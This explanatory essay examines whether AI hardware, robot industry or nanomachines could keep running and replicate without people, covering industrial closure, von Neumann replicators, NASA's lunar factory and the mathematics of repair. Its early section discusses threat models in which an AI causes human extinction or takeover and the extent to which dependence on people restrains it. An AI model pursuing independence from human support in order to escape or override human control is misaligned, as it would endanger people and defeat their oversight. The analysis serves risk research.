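# Could AI Hardware and Nanomachines Sustain Themselves Without People? Replication, Repair, Materials and Adaptation

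## What self-sufficiency means and what AI depends on now

AI software runs on physical machines that people build, power and repair. Self-sufficient AI would be AI with enough equipment to keep itself running and to multiply without any human work. Nothing like that exists today. Writers on the subject usually explain the idea with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies tomorrow and the machines stay as they are. They ask which machines would keep running, for how long, and whether any could increase in number.

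Most of the recent debate uses the definition in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wanted a milestone less open to dispute than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Her definition covers a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly dropped dead. By "indefinitely" she means until growth runs into hard physical limits.

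A year earlier Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed something similar as a definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, his test was whether an AI loaded into a robot body could carry on civilisation by itself if people vanished. That test covers only ability, while Cotra's definition also requires the robots and factories to be in place already. An AI able to run every power station would fail her test if people still ran the power stations and there were too few robots to take over. She considers this a merit because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains soon after they can, and she thinks anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

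The line between dependent and self-sufficient will probably be blurred. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), a paper on machine industry in space, treats dependence as a matter of degree that falls as "industrial closure" rises. Closure is the share of what a system needs to copy itself (materials, parts, energy, information) that it can supply itself. It must import any part it needs but cannot make, such as a chip or a precision bearing. Full closure is hard to achieve even with people involved. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the present AI hardware industry as mutually dependent, with no country or company self-sufficient.

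For now, nothing would grow in the last part of the thought experiment. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing people from any major sector of the economy still cuts its output to zero. She thinks it more likely than not that within ten years this will no longer be true of the AI industry as a whole. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, her opponent in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, gives a median of fifty years.

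Self-sufficiency bears on the risk of human extinction because an AI that killed everyone too early would cut off its own support. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, argues that people run the grid, make the spare parts and staff the chip industry, so an AI that wiped out humanity in something like the present world would likely doom itself. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), a Scientific American opinion article by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, describes his team's attempt to work out whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. It lists four things the AI would need: the goal of extinction, control of the physical systems that do the killing, people willing to help and hide it for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. The AI would need the last because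 some people would survive the collapse of society, and killing them would take further work. Dependence on people restrains only an AI that cares about its own future, and it does not rule out a takeover that keeps people alive as workers. How much protection it gives is disputed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry.

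### Four demands

Surviving without people involves four different things, and arguments about it often wrongly assume that a system that can do one of them can do all four.

The most urgent need is to stay powered, because a computer stops within moments of losing current. Stored software may survive on a disk for years, but if nothing can switch the machine back on, the software is little more than preserved.

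A self-sufficient system must also repair and replace its parts. Engineers measure how often machines break by their failure rate, the expected number of failures per machine per unit of time. If the rate is constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures. Even a low rate produces many failures in a large installation. If each of 100,000 chips failed on average once in five years (an invented figure, for illustration), the site would lose about 55 a day. This calculation assumes the failures are unrelated. Averages don't predict the damage from a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables many supposedly independent units at once.

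Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, points out that an AI, unlike an organism, can copy its software almost independently of any particular body, but still needs a body to run. Cotra expects a growing AI population to start by compressing itself into smaller models or writing more efficient code, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings run out, the population needs more chips, buildings and power stations, and its growth rate depends on replication time, the time a system takes to build one full copy of itself. Nobody knows what the replication time would be for robots. According to *The industrial explosion*, an essay on automated industry, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years with people working in the factories.

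Adaptation is the requirement people most often overlook. Deposits get used up, and a machine economy would heat and pollute its own surroundings. Cotra adds rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage power grids. A system needs robustness, the ability to keep working despite damage, errors or changed conditions. Over longer periods it must also change its own design, which it could do through deliberate engineering or through evolvability, the ability of a replicating system to produce heritable variants, some of which work better.

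A system must do all four of these things to meet Cotra's definition, and it can easily do some without the others. A solar-powered server in the desert may stay powered for years but repair nothing. A data centre with robot technicians and a warehouse of spares can repair itself until the spares run out, without ever making a chip. A factory that copied itself perfectly would still stop when its particular ore ran out if it could not learn to use another.

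Yamakawa's own breakdown is more detailed, with 21 "self-sustaining technologies" in five groups: upkeep and replication of hardware, management of energy and resources, sensing, learning and adaptation, and communication. It is a useful checklist and a reminder that machines must detect a fault before they can fix it. His estimates of difficulty deserve much less weight, because he drew up the list with ChatGPT's help and then asked several chatbots to rate each item. The paper's suggestion that full self-sustainability could take more than a century rests on those ratings.

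### What one AI model depends on

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, is stored as a file of numbers. Running it requires accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) built for the arithmetic that AI models use. A large model needs many of them at once. They sit in servers alongside fast memory, power supplies and network equipment. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs fans, pumps and chillers. If the cooling fails, the servers must soon shut down or they will burn out.

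Few people work at this level. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis by the firm Data Centre Geeks, which found that an AI data centre typically employs 15 to 300 people. Meta's far larger Hyperion site in Louisiana should have about 1,000 permanent jobs after employing 7,500 people in construction. Meta has also begun trying to automate some of the remaining work. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes a finger-like device that presses power buttons, two-armed robots that handle cables under human supervision, and an arm on a lift for reseating components. These are trials of single tasks, with a person there to help when a robot gets stuck.

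AI also depends on electricity. Most data centres draw on a grid, and AI Impacts stresses how many human jobs that involves, from operating the plants to making replacements for the many parts that can break. Machines do some of the labour here too. Ten autonomous 72-ton machines drive nearly 1,000 steel beams into the ground each day at a solar site that will help to power Hyperion, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. But people still made the steel and the panels and fitted the sensors to the machines.

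AI accelerators wear out. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years, though chips that run cool and clean may last a good deal longer. Replacements come from a fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips, which has to get almost everything right to achieve a good yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and nobody has written down. Lee guesses that if the whole semiconductor workforce disappeared and left its machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, though he says he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. AI Impacts also describes skills that pass from engineer to engineer through apprenticeship and that other organisations have found hard to copy.

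A fab cannot make its own tools either. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* identifies several steps in the supply chain with very few substitutes. The Dutch company ASML is "uniquely important" in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC is central to making and packaging those chips, and a handful of Korean and US firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that goes beside them. These companies depend on suppliers of refined materials, which in turn depend on mines, including the specialised mines that produce quartz pure enough for the semiconductor industry. The whole supply chain also depends on ships, trucks and roads to move goods from one stage to the next.

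Lee worries that this part of the chain needs people in many different places. A machine may do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person on site for the rest, at a particular mine in Chile or in the crawl space where a fibre-optic cable runs, so a few skilled people in one place could not do all the work.

It is also hard to say where the chain ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. Mining trucks, power stations and the fabs themselves all contain chips, so the industries that supply chipmaking also depend on it. One way to trace these links is to use input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses them to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could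 grow. Cotra would like a more specific map of the whole AI production stack, showing which tasks people do and which ones robots do.

AI depends on more than hardware. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes AI production as relying on natural resources, labour and data, with some of the labour going into curating and refining the data. A finished model can run without the people who do this work, but training a successor for a changed world might require them, unless the machines could gather and check their own data.

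The links would fail at very different speeds. The model stops almost at once if it loses power or cooling. Losing the fabs has no effect until the spare chips run out, and losing a mine may have no effect for even longer, until stocks of refined material are gone. So a data centre still running a month after everyone died would provide very little evidence that it could sustain itself indefinitely.

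### Three physical forms

The least demanding proposal is software spread over many existing computers. An AI that had copied itself onto machines in many countries would not depend on any one building, so it could withstand local damage. Some of those machines might have solar panels or other local power, so at least one copy would probably stay powered. The AI could keep copying itself only while there were computers to copy onto, and it would have no way to repair or build them. With a few robots under its control, it could strip chips and panels from abandoned buildings while it learned how to make new ones, but by then it would be on its way to the next form.

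A robot-run industrial economy is meant to meet all four demands by having machines do what people do now. Robots would tend the power stations, replace worn parts, build more robots and fabs, and open new mines when old ones ran out, while AI systems did the science and planning. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, expect three phases: AI directing human workers, then "autonomous replicators", then manufacturing with atomic precision. The robots need not look like people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* that machines making more machines does not mean hordes of robots building more robots. Lee also expects specialised machines to win most jobs, but he thinks each one tends to leave a small task for a human next to it. Every process in this economy already works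 with people present, but the chain of processes is long, and machines would have to supply and run every step without people.

Nanomachines would shorten the supply chain. A nanomachine is a machine whose working parts measure billionths of a metre, whether designed or found in a living cell. The best-known proposal is the molecular assembler, which would build products, including copies of itself, by placing molecules or atoms under program control. Cotra imagines AI eventually running inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, able to replicate within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such a system is also meant to meet all four demands. It would draw energy from its surroundings and replace a broken unit by growing another, without fabs or specialised mines. It would have to adapt through redesign or heritable variation, though heritable variation could also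 change its original goals. Bacteria already copy themselves in this way, but they do not run AI models, and nobody has built a nanomachine that does. Even on Cotra's account, the work would begin in ordinary laboratories, with an AI in a data centre directing people and robots, so nanomachines would also depend at first on the long supply chain they are supposed to replace.

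## How a machine can copy itself, and what it must still import

A machine economy that grew without people would need machines that make machines, including the ones that do the making. Many people have doubted that this is possible even in theory. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), NASA's report on a ten-week summer study in 1980, lists the usual objections. One is that a machine can only build something simpler than itself. No number of cars, for example, could build the assembly line that made them. Another is that a machine would need a full description of itself to work from. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

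The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that neither objection holds and that a machine can, in principle, copy itself. Building one is much harder, mostly because it needs parts and materials that his argument took for granted.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann divided a self-copying machine into four components. The constructor reads a description of a machine and builds it from parts within reach. The copier duplicates a description without acting on it, as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe without cooking anything. The controller runs the other two in the right order. The fourth component is a tape that holds a description of the constructor, copier and controller, but not of the tape itself.

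If A, B and C stand for the constructor, copier and controller, and φ(X) for a description of X, the whole machine is A + B + C + φ(A + B + C). It copies itself in three steps:

1. C passes the tape to A, which follows it and builds a new A, B and C. These have no tape yet, so they can do nothing.
2. C passes the same tape to B, which makes a second tape.
3. C puts the second tape into the new machine and switches it on.

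The machine avoids an endless regress by using its description in two ways. It first follows the tape as instructions, and then B copies the tape's marks without interpreting them, so the tape never has to describe itself. Living cells do much the same when they read their DNA to make proteins and, in a separate process, copy it for the next cell. Von Neumann lectured on the subject several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

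The scheme fails if any component is missing. Without the constructor, the machine only makes more tapes. Without the copier, it builds a complete body with no tape, so the new machine cannot reproduce. Without the controller, nothing ensures that the new machine gets its tape before it starts. Without the tape, the constructor has no instructions to follow, although Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that a machine could instead inspect a switched-off twin and build from what it found.

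Von Neumann's constructor is also universal, meaning that it can build any described machine that the available parts allow. If the tape describes A, B, C and an extra device D, the offspring has D even if the parent did not, so a machine can build something more complex than itself. Any change to the tape also passes to later generations, so copying errors could accumulate.

Von Neumann worked the idea out in two settings. In the first, an informal one, a robot sits in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the part specified on its tape, and throws it back if not. The second, a rigorous one, is an endless checkerboard on which every square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann proved that a pattern of squares on this board could build a copy of itself. Nobody published a complete working version until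 1995, when Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento did so with slightly different rules. Their machine's body filled 6,329 squares and its tape 145,315, and making one copy took about 63 billion time steps.

Neither setting is much like a factory. NASA's team pointed out that the sea supplies exactly the parts the robot needs, and that these parts are already quite sophisticated. Von Neumann himself had remarked that one could make self-copying trivial by making the parts complicated enough. The NASA team's example was a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. The checkerboard has no materials at all. A machine there never runs short of blank squares, uses no fuel and does not wear out. It is also so poor at detecting the state of an unfamiliar square that it could hardly repair itself or anything else.

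### Kinds of closure

The NASA team split closure into three requirements. A system has closure of matter if it can obtain and shape all the material in its own body. It has closure of energy if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy. It has closure of information if it can direct the whole process without outside control. Closure of parts belongs under matter but needs a separate check of whether the system can make every one of its own parts, down to the last screw. A fully closed system still takes in sunlight and ore, but it collects them itself.

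Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, treats near-100 per cent closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue for the field. A system can be close to full closure in one of these and far from it in another. A workshop with about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all of its own parts, so it is close to full closure of matter, but a person directs the cutting and assembles the parts, and the electricity comes from outside. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who surveyed self-replicating machines in a 2004 book, rank closure of energy as harder than closure of matter, and closure of control as the hardest.

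When the factory cannot make one of its parts, an engineer adds a machine that can. The new machine has parts of its own, some of which the factory cannot make either. NASA's team noted that this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each needs, on average, half a new kind. The additions run 500, 250, 125 and so on, and the list levels off at 2,000. If each needs 0.9 of a new kind, the list levels off at 10,000, and if each needs one or more, it grows without limit. Besides being able to make every kind of part, the factory must make enough of each, quickly enough to finish a copy on time.

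An industrial economy with people in it passes the test, because its machines together make all its machines. The team admitted that nobody knew how small such an economy could be. That is still the main unknown for self-sufficient AI, which would need either a large part of today's industry or a much smaller set of machines that nobody has yet fully designed.

### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study is the most detailed attempt at a design. Its participants wanted a factory that would land on the Moon as a "seed", use lunar soil and sunlight, and either grow or build copies of itself. In the version they worked out most fully, five paving robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and other robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it. A chemical section separates the soil into elements, a fabrication section makes parts, and an assembly section puts them together. A central computer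 controls the factory, which sits under a canopy of solar cells. The seed takes a year to unfold into a disc 120 metres across.

The team assumed that the seed has a mass of 100 tonnes and builds its own mass in new equipment in a year. They chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and partly because it fell between earlier estimates. They called the one-year replication time a "strawman". They then estimated the subsystems one by one and got a total of between 63 and 146 tonnes. The 100-tonne assumption is at least consistent with that range, though some of the subsystem estimates are very loose. Those for the fabrication section run from 137 kilograms to 20 tonnes.

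The study's best-known forecast, an output of a million tonnes a year after ten years, assumes that all the existing factories work together on each new one. If each factory builds only its own copy, the output in the study's table is 51,200 tonnes a year. The ten years are working years, equivalent to twenty calendar years.

The report also mentions a closure of 90 to 96 per cent, but that figure comes from earlier studies of non-replicating space manufacturing and doesn't describe the lunar factory. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent was to come from Earth as "vitamin parts", light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

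For their own factory, the team calculated only the closure of materials. They asked how many kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of product. For a single element, this is R = O / (E × I), where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they assumed to be 93 per cent. Lunar soil is about 13 per cent iron, so a product that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The soil contains only 104 parts per million of carbon, so a product that is 1 per cent carbon would need about 103 kilograms.

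The element that is scarcest relative to demand determines how much soil the factory must dig. A factory built from only 18 elements reaches full closure at 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, while one that used the 84 elements of American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. Yet every mix the team tried passes 90 per cent closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms. The last 10 per cent requires so much more soil that the team thought it might be cheaper to import those materials.

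The report never demonstrated that the lunar manufacturing facility (LMF) could make all its own parts. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report, a proper parts list would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system. The appendix instead assumes that a typical part weighs 0.1 kilograms, which makes about a million parts in the seed. One casting robot would have to make a mould about every 30 seconds, all year. The appendix argues that casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser cutting could produce all the common types of part, such as bolts, shafts, gaskets and wire. The argument is reasonable for parts like bolts, but it doesn't cover chips. For these the appendix allows a separate 7 tonnes of equipment, based on a personal communication, while the main report's table gives 3 tonnes.

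### What a missing four per cent costs

A 100-tonne factory with 96 per cent closure by mass needs 4 tonnes of imported parts for each copy. If its replication time is one year, the number of factories doubles every year and reaches 1,024 after ten years. Building the 1,023 copies takes 4,092 tonnes of imports, including 2,048 tonnes in the last year. In general, a factory of mass M with closure c needs (1 − c) × M × (2ᵏ − 1) of imports for k doublings.

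Demand for imports doubles whenever the number of factories does, so a supplier with fixed output will soon limit their growth. Suppose it can send 40 tonnes of parts a year, enough for ten copies. The factories double each year for four years, from one to sixteen. In the fifth year they could build sixteen copies, but there are only enough imported parts for ten. From then on the total rises by ten a year, so growth is linear instead of exponential, and reaching 1,024 factories takes about 105 years instead of ten. If the supplier disappears, as it would in Cotra's thought experiment, the factories can build one more copy for every 4 tonnes of parts in the warehouse, and then growth stops even if no factory has worn out.

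Raising closure delays the limit that imports place on growth, but only full closure removes it. Going from 96 to 99 per cent cuts the imports needed for each copy to a quarter, but after two more doublings of the population, total demand for imports is back where it was.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same conclusion using a spreadsheet model of lunar industry. In versions of the model where no chips are ever made on the Moon, the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially. Within a few decades the chips alone, though tiny, become too expensive to send.

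Measuring closure by mass also makes a system look more independent than it is. The first set of equipment in this model has a mass of about 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The electronics on the equipment list add up to about 390 kilograms, or 5 per cent. A lunar industry that could make everything except electronics would therefore be about 95 per cent closed by mass, but none of its new excavators or robots would work without electronics from Earth.

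It also cannot close that gap with 5 per cent more equipment. A missing steel bracket would need only one more mould, but chips need lithography machines, very pure chemicals and clean buildings, all of which take further equipment to make. In the model, the third generation of lunar machines has to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the entire original set, so that the fourth can build dust-free laboratories. A more useful measure than mass would be how much extra industry a system needs before it can make the missing parts. By that measure, a factory with 96 per cent closure by mass could be nearly finished or hardly started.

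### Later designs

Metzger and colleagues proposed to reach full closure gradually. Their first machines, unable to copy themselves, would build a cruder second generation from poor alloys. These second-generation machines would be 2.5 times as heavy for the same work, but each later generation would be more capable. The machines would make 90 per cent of their electronics on the Moon in the third generation and 100 per cent in the sixth. In the model, this takes about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of launched equipment. A faster version needs 41 tonnes and ends with as many as 100,000 humanoid robots.

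Their model is useful for showing which numbers matter. The most important is the mass of the equipment divided by the speed at which it makes parts, since this largely determines the replication time. They assumed printers that make 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial machines managed only 0.10 to 0.15, and at that speed each generation could take as long as ten years. They hoped that casting would make up the difference. The model is much less useful for chips. They assumed that after a couple more decades of progress robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, where it is already hard. They also left out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots by remote control until they could work alone.

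Rather than aim for full closure, Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, asked how much of itself a small spacecraft could copy with technology that exists or soon will. Their probe would collect material from asteroids and print its own structural and mechanical parts out of metal clay. It could replicate 47 of its 70 kilograms, which they round up to 70 per cent. The other 23 kilograms of each copy would come from Earth: computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, wiring and the electrical parts of the motors. They thought a probe could in principle make these too, but the machines that print solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, more than the probe itself.

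People can also be an import. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a factory that would make almost all the parts it needs to grow, but would need a team of astronauts to run it, or remote operators on Earth if it were on the Moon. The team has to grow with the factory, so if one factory needed ten people, the 1,024 factories in the earlier example would need 10,240. Such a factory could be almost fully closed in matter and energy and still be unable to run without people.

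Some designers claim full closure, but the claim depends on how they define it. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) aims for full closure with a seed package that turns an asteroid into the frame of a space station, by which it means that the job needs no materials beyond the asteroid and the seed. The seed includes many tools too sophisticated for the robots to make, and the tools they do make are more primitive than the originals. The system could therefore finish one station but could not produce another seed.

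*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) makes a stronger claim. It describes a lunar industry that recycles all its chemical reagents and, with some material from asteroids, is supposed to achieve full physical closure. The paper proposes nuclear fission for power because closure is easier with simple systems and a reactor works through the lunar night. The NASA team had rejected a nuclear plant as too massive and too hard to replicate, and Borgue and Hein rejected one for their probe because asteroids contain so little uranium. Nobody has built any of these systems, and the disagreement over something as basic as the power source suggests that the plans are far from detailed enough to produce a parts list.

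### What laboratory machines have copied

The NASA team also proposed four phases for getting from theory to a working factory, and these make a good scale for judging experiments. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts and subassemblies, and the copy must then do the same to prove that it inherited the ability. In Phase B, the robot also builds other useful things. In Phase C, it must make the parts itself from only bars, sheets and ingots. In Phase D, it starts from ore and soil. The best-known laboratory machines are all near the beginning of this scale.

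In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University built robots out of identical motorised cubes, about 10 centimetres on a side, that swivelled and held on to one another with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes built a second tower of four in about two and a half minutes. But people placed the new cubes at fixed pick-up points, and every cube already contained its motor, magnets and microprocessor. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have worked on small robots that crawl over a lattice and extend it with ready-made blocks, aiming to have them build more robots from the same blocks.

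RepRap is an open-source 3D printer project that also began in 2005. Unlike the cubes, a RepRap printer makes many of its own plastic parts from raw filament, so it gets some way into Phase C. Its owner still has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the new printer by hand.

The most recent of these projects, from Columbia University, is *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), which sets out rules for a robot that grows by absorbing other robots or their parts. The robot may take in energy and ready-made robot modules but no other components, and only robots made of the same modules may physically help it. The module, called the Truss Link, is a bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. On its own it can only crawl forwards and backwards.

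In the main experiment, six links on a carpeted surface joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined into a flat, kite-like shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope. In other trials, a robot shed a dead link and replaced it with one it had found, and a finished tetrahedron helped a flat group of links fold into a second tetrahedron.

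The robots did this with a lot of help. A person controlled the links from a keyboard throughout, directly or by starting pre-written movements. The researchers had also used simulations to find surroundings in which the folding would work, then built the ledge and the obstacle to match. All the links came with motors, electronics and charged batteries. Wyder and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say that their robots could sustain themselves only "given a continued supply of robot material". The experiment did not examine how robots would make the modules, but it is good evidence that simple standard modules make growth and repair easier, since a robot can swap a whole module without diagnosing the fault inside it.

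Demonstrations like these are hard to compare, because a robot that takes parts from a tidy rack has done less than one that finds them scattered on the floor. Gregory Chirikjian, a roboticist then at Johns Hopkins University, proposed measuring the difference with entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty. If a part is equally likely to be in any of n arrangements, its entropy is log₂ n bits. More generally, it is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each arrangement. A part in a known slot has zero entropy, while one equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places on the floor, facing any of 8 ways, has about 13 bits. Six such parts have 78 bits if their arrangements are independent. A robot that removes more of this entropy by itself while building a copy has done more of the copying.

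By this measure the Cornell cubes did very little, because people had already put each one where it needed to be. But the measure covers only how the parts are arranged, not the work needed to make them, so a microprocessor counts for the same number of bits as a blank piece of plastic of the same shape lying on the same floor.

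## Why repair has to outpace wear

If every factory builds one copy of itself a year, the number of factories doubles each year only if none of them ever breaks. Real machines wear out, and when people run them, the labour and parts for repairs come from outside. A self-sufficient system would have to supply both from its own output. If it repaired machines more slowly than they failed, it would shrink, and so would its capacity for repair, because its repairers would be machines too.

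### How machines age

Metal parts that bend or vibrate suffer from fatigue. Each load is far too weak to break the part, but repeated loads lengthen tiny cracks until one runs all the way through. Friction removes material wherever surfaces slide or roll, as in bearings, gears and seals. Water, oxygen and salt corrode metal. Dust gets into bearings, blocks filters and coats parts that need to shed heat. Heat speeds up corrosion, hardens rubber and dries out lubricants, and repeated heating and cooling cracks solder joints because the materials on either side expand by different amounts. Radiation flips bits in memory and damages the crystal structure of chips, much more in space than on the ground. One kind of damage often causes another. For example, a worn bearing vibrates, which fatigues the shaft.

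Chips have no moving parts, but they age in at least three ways. One is electromigration, in which the electrons flowing through a chip's tiny wires push metal atoms along with them, until a gap opens in a wire or a bulge touches the next one. In the late 1960s James Black, an engineer at Motorola, found a formula for the mean time to failure (MTTF) of such a wire:

MTTF = A × J⁻ⁿ × exp(Eₐ / kT)

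Here J is the current density, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant, and Eₐ the activation energy, roughly the energy an atom needs to move. A and n depend on the wire, and n is usually between 1 and 2. If n is 2, halving the current density makes the wire last four times as long. If Eₐ is 0.7 electronvolts, a common textbook value, cooling the chip from 85 to 65 °C makes the wire last nearly four times as long.

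Transistors also slow down with age as electric charges get trapped in and around the thin insulating layer that controls each one. Eventually the chip makes errors when it runs at its normal speed. Defects also build up at random in the same layer, and when enough of them form a path across it, the insulator breaks down and current leaks through.

All of these processes slow down at lower temperatures and voltages, so an AI that was short of chips could make them last longer by running them slowly. Storage also helps, since electromigration stops when no current flows. But stored equipment still corrodes, and its batteries, seals and lubricants still age, so spares have a limited life too.

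### Failure rates

If a machine has a constant failure rate λ, its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), so only 37 per cent of machines last as long as the mean time between failures. For a disk drive, a mean time between failures of a million hours, or 114 years, means that a little under 1 per cent of drives of that type fail each year during their normal service life. It does not mean that a single drive will run that long.

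Real failure rates change with age. Some new machines fail early because of bad parts or poor assembly. The survivors then fail at a low and fairly steady rate from chance events such as power surges, until wear raises the rate. Engineers call the graph of failure rate against age the bathtub curve. They often describe each part with the Weibull formula, h(t) = (β/L)(t/L)^(β − 1), where h is the failure rate at age t and L is the age by which 63 per cent of the machines have failed. The rate falls with age if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1.

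Because some machines fail early, a factory has to make more than it needs. Wear-out is more dangerous because it comes late. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 new machines whose lifetimes average ten years, with a standard deviation of one year. It loses about one machine in the first seven years, and then about 380 in the twelve months around the ten-year mark. A workshop that can replace 100 machines a year, the long-run average, would look more than adequate for seven years and then fall far behind, unless it had built up a stock in those years. A data centre that installs all its equipment at once has the same problem.

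### How many robots repair needs

Suppose the power stations, data centres and other equipment in a machine economy need as much repair work as W robots can do. The robots also need repair, and each takes up a fraction r of one robot's labour. If there are R robots, they must supply W for the other equipment and rR for themselves, so

R = W + rR, which gives R = W / (1 − r).

For W = 100, the economy needs 125 robots if r is 0.2, 500 if r is 0.8, 1,000 if r is 0.9 and 10,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, no number of robots is enough, because each one uses up at least as much labour as it provides.

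The fraction r is a robot's failures per working hour multiplied by the robot-hours each repair takes. A robot that fails every 100 working hours and needs 20 robot-hours of repair has an r of 0.2. Slow repair increases both W and r, because robots take longer to fix the other equipment and each other. If every repair took twice as long, W would rise from 100 to 200 and r from 0.2 to 0.4, and the economy would need 333 robots instead of 125. If repairs took four times as long, it would need 2,000. At five times as long, r would reach 1 and the system would fail, even though each robot could still do every repair. These figures count only working robots. If each robot spent a tenth of its time broken, the economy would need a fleet of 139 to keep 125 working.

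The effect of a repair shortfall depends heavily on who does the repairs. The site in the earlier example has 100,000 chips and loses about 55 a day. If an outside crew replaces 50 a day, the number of working chips falls until daily failures also drop to 50, which happens at about 91,000 chips. If the crew instead consists of robots that the site itself has to sustain, and replacements fall in proportion to the number of working chips, the decline never levels off. The site loses half its chips about every 40 years, or about every seven years if the robots can replace only half of what fails.

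Repairs also need spare parts, and the machines that make the parts need repairs and parts of their own. Suppose each robot uses 0.4 of a parts machine's output, while each parts machine needs 0.6 of a robot's labour and 0.2 of a parts machine's output. Each robot still needs 0.2 of a robot's labour for its own upkeep. To do 100 robots' worth of outside work, the economy now needs 200 robots and 100 parts machines. Of the 200 robots, 100 do the outside work, 40 maintain robots and 60 maintain parts machines.

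If each parts machine needed 1.6 robots instead of 0.6, no number of either would be enough. The robots would still use only a fifth of their labour on themselves, and the parts machines only a fifth of their output, but maintaining each other would consume the rest. So it isn't enough to check that each type of machine can keep up with its own wear.

Economists use the same mathematics for whole industries. If x lists how much of each type of equipment the economy has, d lists what the outside work requires, and the table A shows how much of each type every other type uses up, then x = d + Ax. The solution is x = d + Ad + A²d + …, where the first term covers the outside work, the second covers the upkeep for that, the third covers the upkeep for the upkeep, and so on. The sum is finite only if these terms shrink, which requires the largest eigenvalue of A to be below 1. NASA's rule about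 new kinds of part has the same form, but a factory can satisfy that rule and still fail the eigenvalue condition if it makes the parts too slowly.

Nobody has measured the whole table for the AI industry. The measured reliability of robots would supply only a few of its entries.

### Births and deaths

Machines that copy themselves can replace those that fail. If each machine takes τ years to build a copy and lasts T years on average, a population of N machines builds N/τ new ones a year and loses N/T, so it grows at a rate of about 1/τ − 1/T per year. With an average lifetime of five years, the population doubles in a little over ten months if replication takes one year, and in about 14 years if it takes four. If replication takes six years, the population halves every 21 years.

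A machine with average lifetime T and replication time τ makes T/τ copies on average, and the population grows only if this number is above one. The requirement is stricter if a machine that fails also ruins its unfinished copy. With a constant failure rate, the average number of finished copies is then 1/(e^(τ/T) − 1), which is above one only if the average lifetime is more than about 1.44 times the replication time. Copies that never work raise the requirement further.

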